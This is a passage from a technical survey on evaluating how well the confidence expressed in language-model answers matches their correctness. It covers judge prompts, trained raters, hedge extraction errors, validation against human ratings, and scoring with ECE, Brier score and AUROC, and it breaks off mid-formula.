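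*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a way to build a larger lexicon. Three commercial models supply the hedges, and another model inserts each hedge into a set of unverifiable statements. Three smaller models then rate how confident each statement sounds. Using unverifiable statements is a sensible precaution because it stops the raters from scoring the fact instead of the wording. Each hedge's score is still an average across sentences, so it can be wrong for any one answer.

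A judge model reads the whole answer, so it can handle phrases that no list contains. Its main weakness is that facts from its training data may affect its ratings. Tao and colleagues cite research by Belem and colleagues (2024) showing that the number a language model gives to a hedge depends heavily on its prior beliefs. For example, a judge may rate "I think it was 1961" as more decisive than "I think it was 1962" because Obama was born in 1961. This breaks the rule about outside knowledge and makes correct answers look more decisive than wrong ones. The model under test would then appear better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than it is. One test is to replace the name or date with an invented one and see whether the score changes.

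A trained rater is a model fitted to human scores. Tao and colleagues trained a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, to give a sentence a confidence score, and compared it with judge prompts on sentences that people had rated from 0 to 100. The table shows the mean squared error they reported and its square root, which gives a typical error in points.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error (points out of 100) |
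|---|---|---|
| Prompt by Yona and colleagues, GPT-5 as judge | 278 | 17 |
| Short prompt asking only for a score from 0 to 100, GPT-5 as judge | 183 | 14 |
| Trained rater, labels from language models | 85 | 9 |
| Trained rater, labels from people | 51 | 7 |

The trained rater also took 1.3 seconds to process a benchmark, SimpleQA, for which the GPT-5 judges needed more than ten minutes. But the comparison favours the trained rater in several ways. Language models wrote all the training and test sentences to order at five levels of confidence, so the rater was tested on the same kind of sentence it was trained on. The researchers then discarded human ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for the level, and kept a sentence for testing only if at least three of its five ratings survived, which left 1,622 of 10,000 sentences. People mostly agree on these sentences, and the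 scores cluster by level, which is the pattern the rater learned. Only 64 of the test sentences were at the high-confidence level, so the test provides little evidence about plain statements, which models write most often.

Another comparison favoured prompting. Ghafouri and colleagues, in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), fine-tuned GPT-4o on human ratings of assertiveness. Liu and Cohan report that, on 800 texts, this rater had a standardised squared error of about 0.72, compared with about 0.64 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no such training and used the assertiveness prompt. But they had picked this judge and prompt from many combinations partly because the pair did well on the same texts. In both comparisons the better-scoring method had an advantage on the test data, so neither settles whether training beats prompting. A trained rater is the practical choice for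 very large evaluations, provided someone first checks it on a few hundred sentences from the models under test.

The method that needs the least computation is a parser, code that looks for a fixed pattern. When Tao and colleagues asked models to end with a field called "confidence_score", their parser searched for that label followed by a number. This involves no interpretation, but it works only if the model keeps to the format. Their pattern would miss "I'm about 70% sure" and any number in quotation marks. If a model gave 0.7 instead of 70 on the requested scale of 0 to 100, the parser would accept it, and a script that then divided by 100 would record a confidence of 0.007. Evaluators should report how many replies the parser failed to read, because if a model breaks the format on hard questions, those replies will be missing from the results.

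Many benchmarks tell the model to end with "Final answer:" so that a parser can extract the answer it commits to. If the reply is "Sources differ between 1961 and 1962, and I can't settle it. Final answer: 1961," the parser extracts the right claim but drops the doubt. If the evaluator then treats the extracted answer as unhedged, an openly uncertain reply is scored as a decisive one. The extracted answer is enough for grading correctness, but decisiveness has to be rated from the full text.

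### Negation, stacked hedges, attribution and implicit doubt

The table below uses four short phrases to show where these methods differ. Its hedge detector and lexicon are simple versions that match words. The reference values come from Tao and colleagues' rater instructions and human ratings, and from Yona and colleagues' prompt.

| Wording | Hedge detector | Surveyed lexicon | Reference value |
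|---|---|---|---|
| "There's no doubt" | hedged, if "doubt" is listed | 0.20, if it matches "we doubt" | 1.0 |
| "not really sure", "I think" and "may be" together | hedged | no entry | 0.6 |
| "The general consensus is" | not hedged | no entry | 0.70 |
| "either the first or second episode" | not hedged | no entry | 0.5 each |

Negation can reverse a score without leaving any sign, so the safest approach is to decide whether the assertion is positive or negative before rating it. "It's unlikely that he was born in 1962" can yield the assertion "he was born in 1962" with a decisiveness of 0.2, or "he was not born in 1962" with 0.8. Both are sound, and if he was born in 1961, both give a squared error of 0.04. But if the extractor returns the negative claim and the rater takes 0.2 from the word "unlikely", the squared error becomes 0.64, even though the answer was cautious and right. A two-stage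 design is more exposed to this mistake than a single prompt because one model sets the polarity and another sets the number.

Stacked hedges require a rule for combining phrases, and none of the obvious ones works. Suppose a lexicon gives 0.8 to "I think", 0.5 to "may be" and 0.4 to "not really sure". Multiplying gives 0.16, which treats three expressions of the same doubt as three separate doubts. Averaging gives 0.57, close to the reference value, but absurdly, adding "I think" to a sentence that already has "may be" raises its score from 0.5 to 0.65. Taking the lowest value gives 0.4 and ignores everything else in the sentence. Liu and Cohan avoid the problem by telling models to use at most one hedge per sentence and discarding sentences that have more. This gives cleaner data but leaves out some of the hedging that models do without that instruction. A judge or trained rater is clearly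 better than these rules for scoring stacked hedges.

Attribution complicates extraction as well as the decisiveness rating. From "Some sources say it was 1961", an evaluator could extract either "it was 1961" or "some sources say it was 1961". The second is true as long as such sources exist, so a model could score well by reporting rumours. If the question asks for the year, the evaluator should extract the year and let the attribution lower the decisiveness. The reduction should depend on the source, with "NASA reports" lowering decisiveness less than "some people claim". In Tao and colleagues' data, five human raters gave an average of 70 to a sentence beginning "The general consensus is that", compared with about 78 for a sentence with no attribution or hedge. Neither judge prompt includes an attributed claim among its examples, so an evaluator whose models often cite sources should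 add one or two.

Implicit doubt covers everything that lowers a reader's confidence without a hedging phrase, such as alternatives, a question mark after the answer, or advice to check elsewhere. Only methods that process the whole answer can detect it, and they must also distinguish it from wording that only resembles doubt. "In the early 1960s" is vague but firmly stated. When Yona and colleagues asked a model about the producer of "Right Now", it replied that it was not certain which "Right Now" the user meant, then named two producers in case it was the Van Halen song. The doubt is about which song the user meant, and the answer is firm given the stated condition, so a hedge detector that flags "not certain" would misclassify it. The assertion should keep the condition, as in "the producers of the Van Halen song were Andy Johns and Ted Templeman".

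### Whose reading counts

Researchers usually measure how decisive an answer sounds by averaging people's ratings. This suits evaluations of what users will believe, but the average depends on whom the researchers asked and how. Tao and colleagues told their raters in advance that "There's no doubt" deserves 100, "I believe" 60, "It might have been" 30 and a refusal 0. These examples make the raters more consistent, but the resulting score for "I believe" partly reflects the researchers' own judgment.

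The score for a plain statement matters most, because so many answers contain no hedge. The prompt by Liu and colleagues gives "The answer is 100." a score of 1.0. But human raters gave an unhedged claim about where two people first met an average of about 78, well below the 90 they gave a sentence that began "I'm positive". A model that never hedges and is right 78% of the time is overconfident by 0.22 if a plain statement conveys 1.0, but perfectly calibrated if it conveys 0.78. One sentence and five raters are too little evidence to settle which value is right, but an evaluator should know and report the value the rating method gives to unhedged text.

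An average also hides disagreement among readers. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this, suggesting that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* keeps the disagreement by representing readers' ratings as a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), is the average reading. The sum α + β, called the concentration, is larger when readers agree more closely. For ratings with mean *m* and variance *v*, the fitted concentration is *m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1.

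Suppose two answers both have an average rating of 0.6, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20. The concentrations are 95 and 5, which give the curves Beta(57, 38) and Beta(3, 2). Under the narrow curve, about 2% of readers would think the claim less likely than not, compared with 31% under the wide one. The two answers would get the same single score of 0.6 despite this difference. The paper also uses these curves to define a scoring rule, Faithfulness Divergence.

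The idea is sound, but the data behind it are thinner than one would expect from the mathematics. The "readers" in the experiments are three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each rating an answer three times. Nine scores give a rough estimate of a variance, and that variance mixes disagreement between models with the randomness in each model's ratings, so it may or may not resemble the disagreement among people. The researchers compared their three models with the human ratings from Tao and colleagues, but outliers had already been removed from those ratings, which makes them a weak test of how widely people differ.

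The Beta curve also fits poorly when readers split into two groups. If half the readers rate "I believe the answer is apple" at 0.3 and half at 0.7, the mean is 0.5 and the fitted curve is close to Beta(2.6, 2.6), which has a single peak at 0.5, a rating no reader gave. Plotting the raw ratings for the most common hedges would show such splits. For most evaluations, the mean and interquartile range are enough.

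### The model's own usage

A model might use hedges consistently but not as people do. If "perhaps" always accompanied answers that the model would repeat nine times in ten, anyone who knew this could read "perhaps" as 0.9. Human ratings would make such a model look badly calibrated when it merely speaks its own dialect. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility by measuring what they call marker internal confidence. For one model, one dataset and one hedge, it is the average intrinsic confidence of all the sentences in which the hedge appears:

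marker internal confidence = (sum of intrinsic confidence over sentences with the hedge) ÷ (number of such sentences)

They collected answers from 13 models on 11 datasets, covering factual questions, science exams, commonsense reasoning and detecting made-up content. A judge model extracted the hedge from each sentence and merged near-identical forms. The researchers kept only hedges that appeared at least ten times, and also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker. They estimated intrinsic confidence from 20 repeated answers.

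The earlier test, which predicted a model's confidence from its hedges, shows how stable these values are. Across the 13 models, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and from 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one. Some of the error within a dataset is unavoidable, since using only 20 repeats produces an average error of about 0.05 when the true confidence is 0.9 and 0.09 when it is 0.5. This sampling noise affects both tests, so it doesn't explain why the predictions were worse on new datasets.

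The values for one model, Qwen3-32B, show what happens:

| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

SimpleQA and PopQA contain obscure factual questions, while SciQ contains school science questions. The value of "likely" differs by 0.39 between SimpleQA and SciQ, but the values of "probably" and "possibly" differ by only 0.16 within PopQA. A "possibly" on a science question accompanies a more stable answer than a "probably" on an obscure film. The topic is therefore a better indicator of the model's confidence than the hedge, and no single dictionary could translate the model's hedges into probabilities.

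The ranking of hedges might still carry over from one dataset to another even if the values do not. Liu and Cohan measured this with the rank correlation between the orderings on each pair of datasets, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. With unhedged sentences included, the correlation was 0.68 or above for 11 of the 13 models. When they removed those sentences, it fell for 11 models, to between 0.03 and 0.52.

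| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

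Most of the apparent consistency between datasets therefore came from whether answers were hedged or unhedged, a distinction the old two-way classification already captures. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B, which improved from 0.68 to 0.80, and Qwen3-1.7B, which barely changed.

A low prediction error does not show that a model hedges well. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest errors, but its hedges differ very little from one another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their values averages 8% of the mean. If every hedge accompanies roughly the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict and the choice of hedge carries almost no information. Asking models to reflect on their own certainty did not help. With such a prompt, the standard deviation for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 29% to 13% of the mean.

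Liu and Cohan measured the consistency of whole sentences without first removing the hedges, which may blur these results. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote, "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", and the measured confidence was 1.00. A judge comparing whole sentences could have found agreement because the model named Belgrade every time or because it was equally uncertain every time. Extracting the assertion first would distinguish these two cases.

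Even if a model used each hedge consistently in its own way, that would be of little use to ordinary readers, who will take "perhaps" in its usual sense. Any evaluation of what users will believe should therefore rate hedges by how people read them. The model's own usage helps a developer who wants to treat hedges as a warning signal, for example to decide which answers to send for review. The developer should estimate what each hedge means for that model from the same kind of questions that the system will face, and check that these estimates predict confidence better than just noting whether the answer contains a hedge.

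## Checking the extraction and tracing its errors

An evaluator can't tell a wrong decisiveness rating from a right one without comparing some ratings with human judgements. Researchers mostly do this with hedges whose probabilities people have already estimated in a survey.

### The survey test

In this test, researchers rewrite ordinary model answers to include hedges from the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey. For example, "The producer of *No Clue* was Carl Bessai" becomes "It is highly likely that the producer of *No Clue* was Carl Bessai". The judge model rates the new sentence, and the researchers compare its rating with the average probability that survey respondents gave to "highly likely". They usually summarise the results with two correlations. Pearson's measures how closely the ratings and survey averages follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rank orders.

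In 2024, Yona and colleagues ran an early version of this check with 100 answers. They averaged the judge's ratings for each hedge and plotted the average beside the middle half of the survey responses. They concluded that the two generally agreed, but gave no correlation. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested the same setup on 300 answers to PopQA questions and found a Pearson correlation of 0.210 and a Spearman correlation of 0.063. The Spearman correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero, since its p-value with 300 answers would be about 0.28, although the paper reports 0.03. Liu and colleagues' own prompt, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.665 and a Spearman correlation of 0.643.

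The two checks could disagree this much because one plotted average ratings, whereas Liu and colleagues correlated individual ratings. If a judge rates ten answers containing "likely" anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0, the average may still be 0.7, which matches the survey, and a plot of averages hides the scatter. The correlation is the more relevant test because an evaluation scores individual answers. The comparison of prompts was less fair, because Liu and colleagues tried seven judge models with several prompts and reported the best combination on the same answers they had used to choose it. The seven did not include Gemini Ultra, the judge in the 2024 study, so the change of judge may explain part of the low result.

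Negative hedges could explain more of it. The 2024 prompt lets the judge choose the assertion, so from "It is unlikely that Bessai was the producer" it may extract "Bessai was not the producer" and rate that 0.79. This reading is sound, but the survey value for "unlikely" is about 0.21, so the test would count a large error. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 of the hedges with a probability for each, from 0.92 for "almost certain" to 0.07 for "almost no chance". On those 17, a judge that matched people perfectly but always reversed negative claims in this way would get a Pearson correlation of −0.28. If it reversed half of them, it would get 0.48. Neither study reports how often this happened. In a repeat of the test, saving the extracted assertion beside each rating would make it possible to check for reversals.

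### What a high correlation can hide

Gani and colleagues needed a new judge because Google was withdrawing Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tested two newer models on 300 short hedged answers and about 760 longer texts, giving the models the texts either one at a time or 20 to a prompt. The typical errors below are the square roots of their mean squared errors, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge and texts per prompt | Pearson, short | Typical error, short | Pearson, long | Typical error, long |
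|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1 | 0.872 | 0.14 | 0.617 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20 | 0.884 | 0.14 | 0.629 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 1 | 0.436 | 0.33 | 0.599 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 20 | 0.827 | 0.17 | 0.494 | 0.20 |

The 0.884 is less impressive than it looks, because the survey's 17 hedges fall into two widely separated groups, nine with probabilities of 0.51 or more and eight with 0.25 or less. A rater that gave every hedge in the upper group the same high score and every hedge in the lower group the same low score would reach a Pearson correlation of 0.94 and a Spearman correlation of 0.87 without telling "almost certain" from "better than even". Gemini 2.5 Flash had a Spearman correlation of 0.869. The hedges in models' answers mostly express better-than-even confidence, so an evaluator should also compute the correlation within the upper group alone.

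The prompt also contains some of the survey's results. Four of its scored examples use hedges from the survey ("probably", "about even", "we doubt" and "little chance") and give them scores that match the listed probabilities. Its instructions rank eight more in pairs, for example rating "likely" as more assertive than "probable". Only five of the 17 hedges appear in neither place. Because Liu and colleagues wrote most of this prompt and Gani and colleagues adapted it, the hints may have raised both sets of results. The 2024 prompt contained no such hints, so the comparison between the two prompts partly measured the effect of giving the judge survey values. A fair test would use only hedges that the prompt does not mention.

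Even a fair version would cover little of what models write, because the 300 answers have fewer than 20 human values among them. Tao and colleagues collected their own ratings partly because the 2024 study relied on such a short list.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study of 80 models, tested its judge, Llama 4 Maverick, on claims that nobody could check, such as "Olga believes it is doubtful that their boss owns a blue car". The researchers combined 30 names, 13 hedges and 20 statements into 7,800 sentences, and the judge put the hedges in a sensible order. Unlike the survey test, this one prevents the judge's factual knowledge from affecting its scores. However, its prompt differed from the one used to score the 80 models' answers, so the test shows that the judge can interpret hedges but not that the scoring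 prompt works.

### Batches and longer texts

Rating 20 texts in one prompt nearly doubled Flash-Lite's correlation on short answers, from 0.436 to 0.827. This may be because a weak judge can rank sentences side by side more easily than it can place each one on an abstract scale, though Gani and colleagues did not test this. On long texts, batching lowered the same judge's correlation from 0.599 to 0.494. A validation result therefore applies only to one combination of judge, prompt, batch size and kind of text, and an evaluator who changes any of these has to repeat the check.

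Batching also introduces a risk that a rating may depend on the other texts in the prompt. "I think it was 1961" could receive a lower score among 19 plain statements than among 19 refusals. If each batch contains answers from only one model, this effect will differ between models and could be mistaken for a difference in how they hedge. Mixing answers from different models within batches and rating a few hundred answers twice, in batches with different texts, would reveal the effect.

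For long texts, the human scores are the assertiveness ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues collected for *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. Liu and colleagues' judge reached a Pearson correlation of 0.680 and a Spearman correlation of 0.663 on 800 of these texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, run in batches, reached 0.629 and 0.530. These lower figures are hard to interpret because a long passage may contain both firm and doubtful claims, which a single score has to average. The raters were also judging tone, so a judge that rated only the probability of truth would score lower. A correlation near 0.65 is decent evidence that a judge rates assertiveness roughly as people do, but weak evidence about its ratings of individual claims in a long answer.

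The squared errors in these papers are not comparable, so anyone quoting one should give its scale. Liu and colleagues' 0.635 is consistent with standardised scores, for which the squared error is 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the Pearson correlation. Gani and colleagues' 0.038, for a very similar test, is on a scale from 0 to 1. Ghafouri and colleagues report about 1.08 for their best rater, a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

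### The kinds of error

Correlations don't show why a rating is wrong. The table lists errors that an evaluator should look for by hand, with invented replies as examples. The replies are to the question "When was Obama born?" unless the row gives another.

| Error | Reply | Recorded | Better reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong assertion | "He took office in 2009 and was born in 1961." | 2009 | 1961 |
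| missed hedge | "1961. Then again, I may be confusing him with someone else." | 1961, at 1.0 | 1961, at about 0.5 |
| misattached hedge | "In Honolulu, probably in 1961." (asked where) | Honolulu, at 0.7 | Honolulu, at 1.0 |
| punt read as certainty | "I don't know." | 1.0 | punt, no rating |
| evasion read as an answer | "There is not enough information." | 1.0 | punt, no rating |
| alternatives collapsed | "It was either 1961 or 1962." | 1961, at 1.0 | each year, at 0.5 |
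| broken reply read as doubt | an explanation that stops before the answer | 0.1 | parsing failure |
| correctness judge swayed | "I'm not sure, but it was 1961." | wrong | right |

Wrong assertions are most likely when a reply contains two facts of the same kind, or when the question itself is confused. One real question asks who plays Drew's boyfriend in the television series *The Night Shift*. The reply says the boyfriend is Rick Lincoln, "played by Luke Macfarlane". The question asks for the actor, but the reference answer is "Rick", so an extractor that correctly returns the actor is marked wrong and one that returns the character is marked right.

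Different prompts give punts opposite scores. The 2024 prompt gives them the maximum, 1.0, as a placeholder. Liu and colleagues and Gani and colleagues kept that score, while the 80-model study copied the prompt's examples almost word for word but changed the score to 0.0. The placeholder is harmless if the evaluator drops the reply. But Gani and colleagues rate each step of a model's reasoning as a whole, without extracting claims, so an admission of ignorance could be counted as complete certainty. Some of Tao and colleagues' human raters also scored refusals as certain, giving them 100 out of 100 instead of the required 0.

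"There is not enough information" is harder to classify because, like "unanswerable", it can be a correct answer or a punt. The rating prompt by Liu and colleagues scores the phrase 1.0 and does not include the question, so the judge lacks the information to distinguish the two. Suppose a test has 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and a model gives this reply to 90 of the unanswerable ones and 30 of the answerable ones. Rating all 120 replies 1.0 and grading them gives 75% accuracy at full confidence, an overconfidence of 0.25. The evaluator should treat such replies as assertions when the test includes unanswerable questions, and as punts when it does not.

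A model can look overconfident or underconfident if the extractor fails to split alternatives into separate assertions. For example, a model might give 100 replies of the form "either X or Y", where one of the two is always right and each is right half the time. Splitting them gives 200 assertions with a decisiveness of 0.5, half of them true, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If the extractor keeps only X and the rater, seeing no hedge, scores its decisiveness at 1.0, the 100 assertions are 50% accurate and the model looks overconfident by 0.5. If the extractor keeps "X or Y" as one claim and the rater scores it 0.5, all 100 are true and the model looks underconfident by 0.5.

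In the 80-model study, weak models could score well because they failed to follow instructions. All the models were asked to answer multiple-choice questions in a fixed format, but small models often ignored the instructions. The judge tended to read the resulting replies as very uncertain, and many of them were also wrong, so its ratings appeared to separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-0.6B, which answered 25% of questions correctly, had an AUROC of 0.76 with rated hedges but 0.53 with its own percentages. The much larger Qwen3-32B had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.69. The smaller model scored higher on rated hedges, but the judge was mostly detecting its failures to follow instructions.

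### When hedges change the correctness verdict

The last error in the table occurs outside the decisiveness rating, but it distorts any comparison between decisiveness and correctness. Lee and colleagues measured it in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). They took 2,000 answers that people had marked right or wrong and used GPT-4o to add a phrase expressing either confidence or doubt. Human annotators checked the results. Five judge models graded each version against the reference answer. The added phrases did not change what the answers claimed, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

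All five judges changed some verdicts, and phrases of doubt generally counted against an answer more than phrases of confidence did. Larger models were less affected. People who graded the same kind of material based their verdicts on the content. The table shows how often two of the judges agreed with the human labels on GPT-4's answers.

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, doubtful | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, doubtful |
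|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |

The small judge became better at catching wrong answers only because it rejected far more answers of every kind. People marked 84.4% of these answers correct. Based on each judge's rates, the small judge would put accuracy at 88% for the plain versions and 42% for the doubtful ones, while the large judge would put it at 85% and 81%.

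This bias makes hedging look more informative than it is. If a model added doubt to half of its answers at random, its hedges would carry no information, so the AUROC should be 0.5. The measured AUROC would be 0.53 with the large judge's error rates but about 0.75 with the small judge's, which could easily be mistaken for a good result.

Verdict changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a judge's accuracy. Adding doubt changed 13.5% of the large judge's verdicts on wrong answers, but its accuracy moved by only 8.3 points. Lee and colleagues therefore report a verdict switch rate, the share of all verdicts that change in either direction. This is a better statistic for checking a judge than the change in accuracy.

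These judges are old, and the trend with size suggests that current models would do better. But *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) still found that confident wording could shift a judge's preference between otherwise identical summaries. Grading only the extracted assertion avoids this problem. An evaluator who has to grade full replies can regrade a few hundred with the hedges deleted and report how often the grade changes.

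### From rating errors to final scores

The rule for counting punts affects both mean decisiveness and apparent overconfidence. Suppose a model punts on 100 of 1,000 questions. It answers the other 900 with a mean decisiveness of 0.80 and gets 675 of them right.

| Punts count as | Mean decisiveness | Accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| decisiveness 1, wrong | 0.82 | 0.675 | 0.145 |
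| decisiveness 0, wrong | 0.72 | 0.675 | 0.045 |
| nothing (dropped) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The rule for scoring punts can also distort the measured effect of a prompt. If an instruction to express uncertainty raised punts from 1% to 10%, as in the 2024 study, and lowered the decisiveness of the remaining answers from 1.00 to 0.80, the measured fall in decisiveness would be 0.20 with punts dropped, 0.18 with punts counted as 1, and 0.27 with punts counted as 0.

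Errors in the ratings themselves may be random or may all go in the same direction, with quite different consequences. The next table shows faithfulness scores under four raters for three models: one whose true decisiveness equals its intrinsic confidence, one whose decisiveness is 0.15 lower, and one whose decisiveness is 0.15 higher. The random rater is 0.10 too high half the time and 0.10 too low the other half.

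| Rater | Perfectly faithful | Underconfident by 0.15 | Overconfident by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no error | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| always 0.10 too high | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| always 0.10 too low | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| random, 0.10 either way | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the judge's confidence ratings are all too high or too low by the same amount, a poorly calibrated model can score better than a perfectly calibrated one. Most models are overconfident, so a judge that rates confidence too low will tend to make them look better calibrated than they are. The survey test's two correlations don't detect this shift, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves both unchanged. AUROC doesn't change either, unless ratings pile up at 0 or 1. To detect the shift, the evaluator has to check the average signed difference between the judge's ratings and people's.

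Random error lowers the perfectly faithful model's score and leaves the other two unchanged, so it narrows the score difference between good and bad hedging. If errors are roughly normal, the average gap for a perfect model is about 0.8 times the typical error. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error of 0.14 on short answers would therefore limit a perfect model's score to about 0.89. Flash-Lite's error of 0.33, when rating one text at a time, would limit it to about 0.74. Sampling error in intrinsic confidence lowers the limit further. With 20 repeats and a true confidence of 0.5, the limit with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge would be about 0.86. A model that never hedges mostly avoids this penalty, because a judge can easily give every plain statement 1.0.

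Rating errors also shrink correlations. If the errors are unrelated to the model's confidence, the measured correlation between decisiveness and confidence equals the true correlation multiplied by the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. A true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as 0.44 if the judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.884, as 0.33 at 0.665, and as 0.11 at 0.210.

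The 2024 study found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence, even when it asked models to hedge. If the later check of that setup is accurate, rating errors alone could produce such a result. The study's other main finding, that models given an ordinary prompt do not hedge at all, is much less vulnerable to these errors, because the judge only has to recognise plain statements.

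### A checking routine

The most useful check is a hand-labeled sample with enough examples of each kind of wording. A random sample would contain too few of the rarer kinds. If a model hedges 5% of its answers, 200 random answers will contain about ten hedges. A better sample has about 25 each of plain statements, single hedges, stacked hedges, negations, attributed claims, alternatives, punts and replies with several claims. If the judge mishandles one in ten cases of some kind, 25 examples of that kind will include at least one mistake 93% of the time.

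The labellers should write down the assertion first and its decisiveness second, without seeing the judge's output. Two people should label at least part of the sample, because a judge cannot be expected to agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. The evaluator can then report the average signed error and the average absolute error for each kind of wording. An overall error rate should weight each kind by how common it is, and should be reported alongside the separate rates because it can hide large errors on less common wording. For example, if the judge is wrong on 2% of plain statements and 30% of hedged ones, and a tenth of answers contain hedges, the overall rate is only 4.8%.

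A second judge, preferably a model from another developer with a separately written prompt, can then rate the whole dataset. If both judges follow the same prompt and it includes a rule that a punt gets 1.0, they will agree on that rating, but their agreement is no evidence that it is right. Any time left for labelling by hand is best spent on the answers where the judges disagree.

Punts, claims that a question is unanswerable, and parsing failures need separate counts for every model and prompt. In the 80-model study, the researchers dropped an average of 17% of replies because their scripts could not extract an answer or a confidence score. For Qwen3-0.6B, they excluded up to 5,000 of about 12,000 replies. To show that the smaller samples were still reliable, they took random subsets of GPT-4.1 mini's answers and found that results stayed stable with half the data. But the main worry is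 that the unreadable replies differ from the rest, and random subsets cannot test for that. Bounds on accuracy are more informative. If 17% of replies are missing and 60% of the others are correct, accuracy over all questions could be anywhere from 50% to 67%.

Finally, the evaluator should recompute the main score under each judge and each defensible rule for punts. This takes little computing compared with measuring intrinsic confidence, because the model's stored answers and their repeats can be reused. If one judge gives two models faithfulness scores of 0.62 and 0.58, and the other gives them 0.57 and 0.60, the evaluation has not established which model hedges more faithfully, however many questions it contains.

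## Scoring decisiveness against correctness

An evaluator who has chosen to compare decisiveness with correctness has two numbers for each assertion. Its decisiveness is *d*, and its correctness, *y*, is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Each of three standard scores summarizes *N* such pairs in a single number. The scores measure different things and can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

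Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether claims worded with a given confidence are true about that often. The evaluator sorts the assertions into bins by decisiveness, usually ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and finds the gap between accuracy and average decisiveness in each. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of assertions in the bin, *n*:

ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |accuracy − average decisiveness|, summed over bins

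The Brier score measures how far the decisiveness of each claim was from the truth, with large misses counting for disproportionately more:

Brier score = Σ (*d* − *y*)² ÷ *N*, summed over assertions

AUROC measures whether firmer wording picks out the correct answers. It compares every correct answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = P(correct answer has higher *d*) + ½ × P(both have the same *d*)

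Lower is better for the first two scores and higher is better for AUROC. The ½ term for ties is easy to forget because ties are rare when confidence is a continuous number. Ties are very common when confidence comes from hedges, since thousands of answers may share a decisiveness of 1.0 or 0.8.

### Ten answers from each model

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A words every answer with the same decisiveness, 0.6. Model B gives five of its correct answers with a decisiveness of 0.9, and the sixth and all four wrong answers with 0.3. Model C states every answer without hedging.

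| Model | Decisiveness | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 for five, 0.3 for five | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| C | 1.0 for all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Model B's firm answers are 100% correct at a decisiveness of 0.9, and its doubtful ones are 20% correct at 0.3, so both gaps are 0.10. The squared error is 0.01 for each of the five firm answers, 0.49 for the doubtful answer that was right, and 0.09 for each of the four that were wrong, so the mean over all ten is 0.09. Of the 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one is firmer in 20 and equally firm in four. Counting each tie as half gives 22 ÷ 24, or 0.92. Giving ties no credit would lower the score to 0.83, and dropping them would raise it to 1.0.

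Model A scores best of the three on ECE alone, although all of Model B's firm answers are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can push its ECE toward zero just by always predicting its overall accuracy.

Real models come close to doing this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals on the same 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. After recalibration, stated confidence had a ten-bin ECE of 0.033, slightly better than the 0.034 of a probe of the models' internal activations. But in nine of the ten groups of results, the recalibrated confidence never rose above 0.50. Its Brier score was 0.171, worse than the probe's 0.152 and the 0.147 of the third signal, which the paper calls behavioral consensus.

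The Brier score can register both kinds of failure because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

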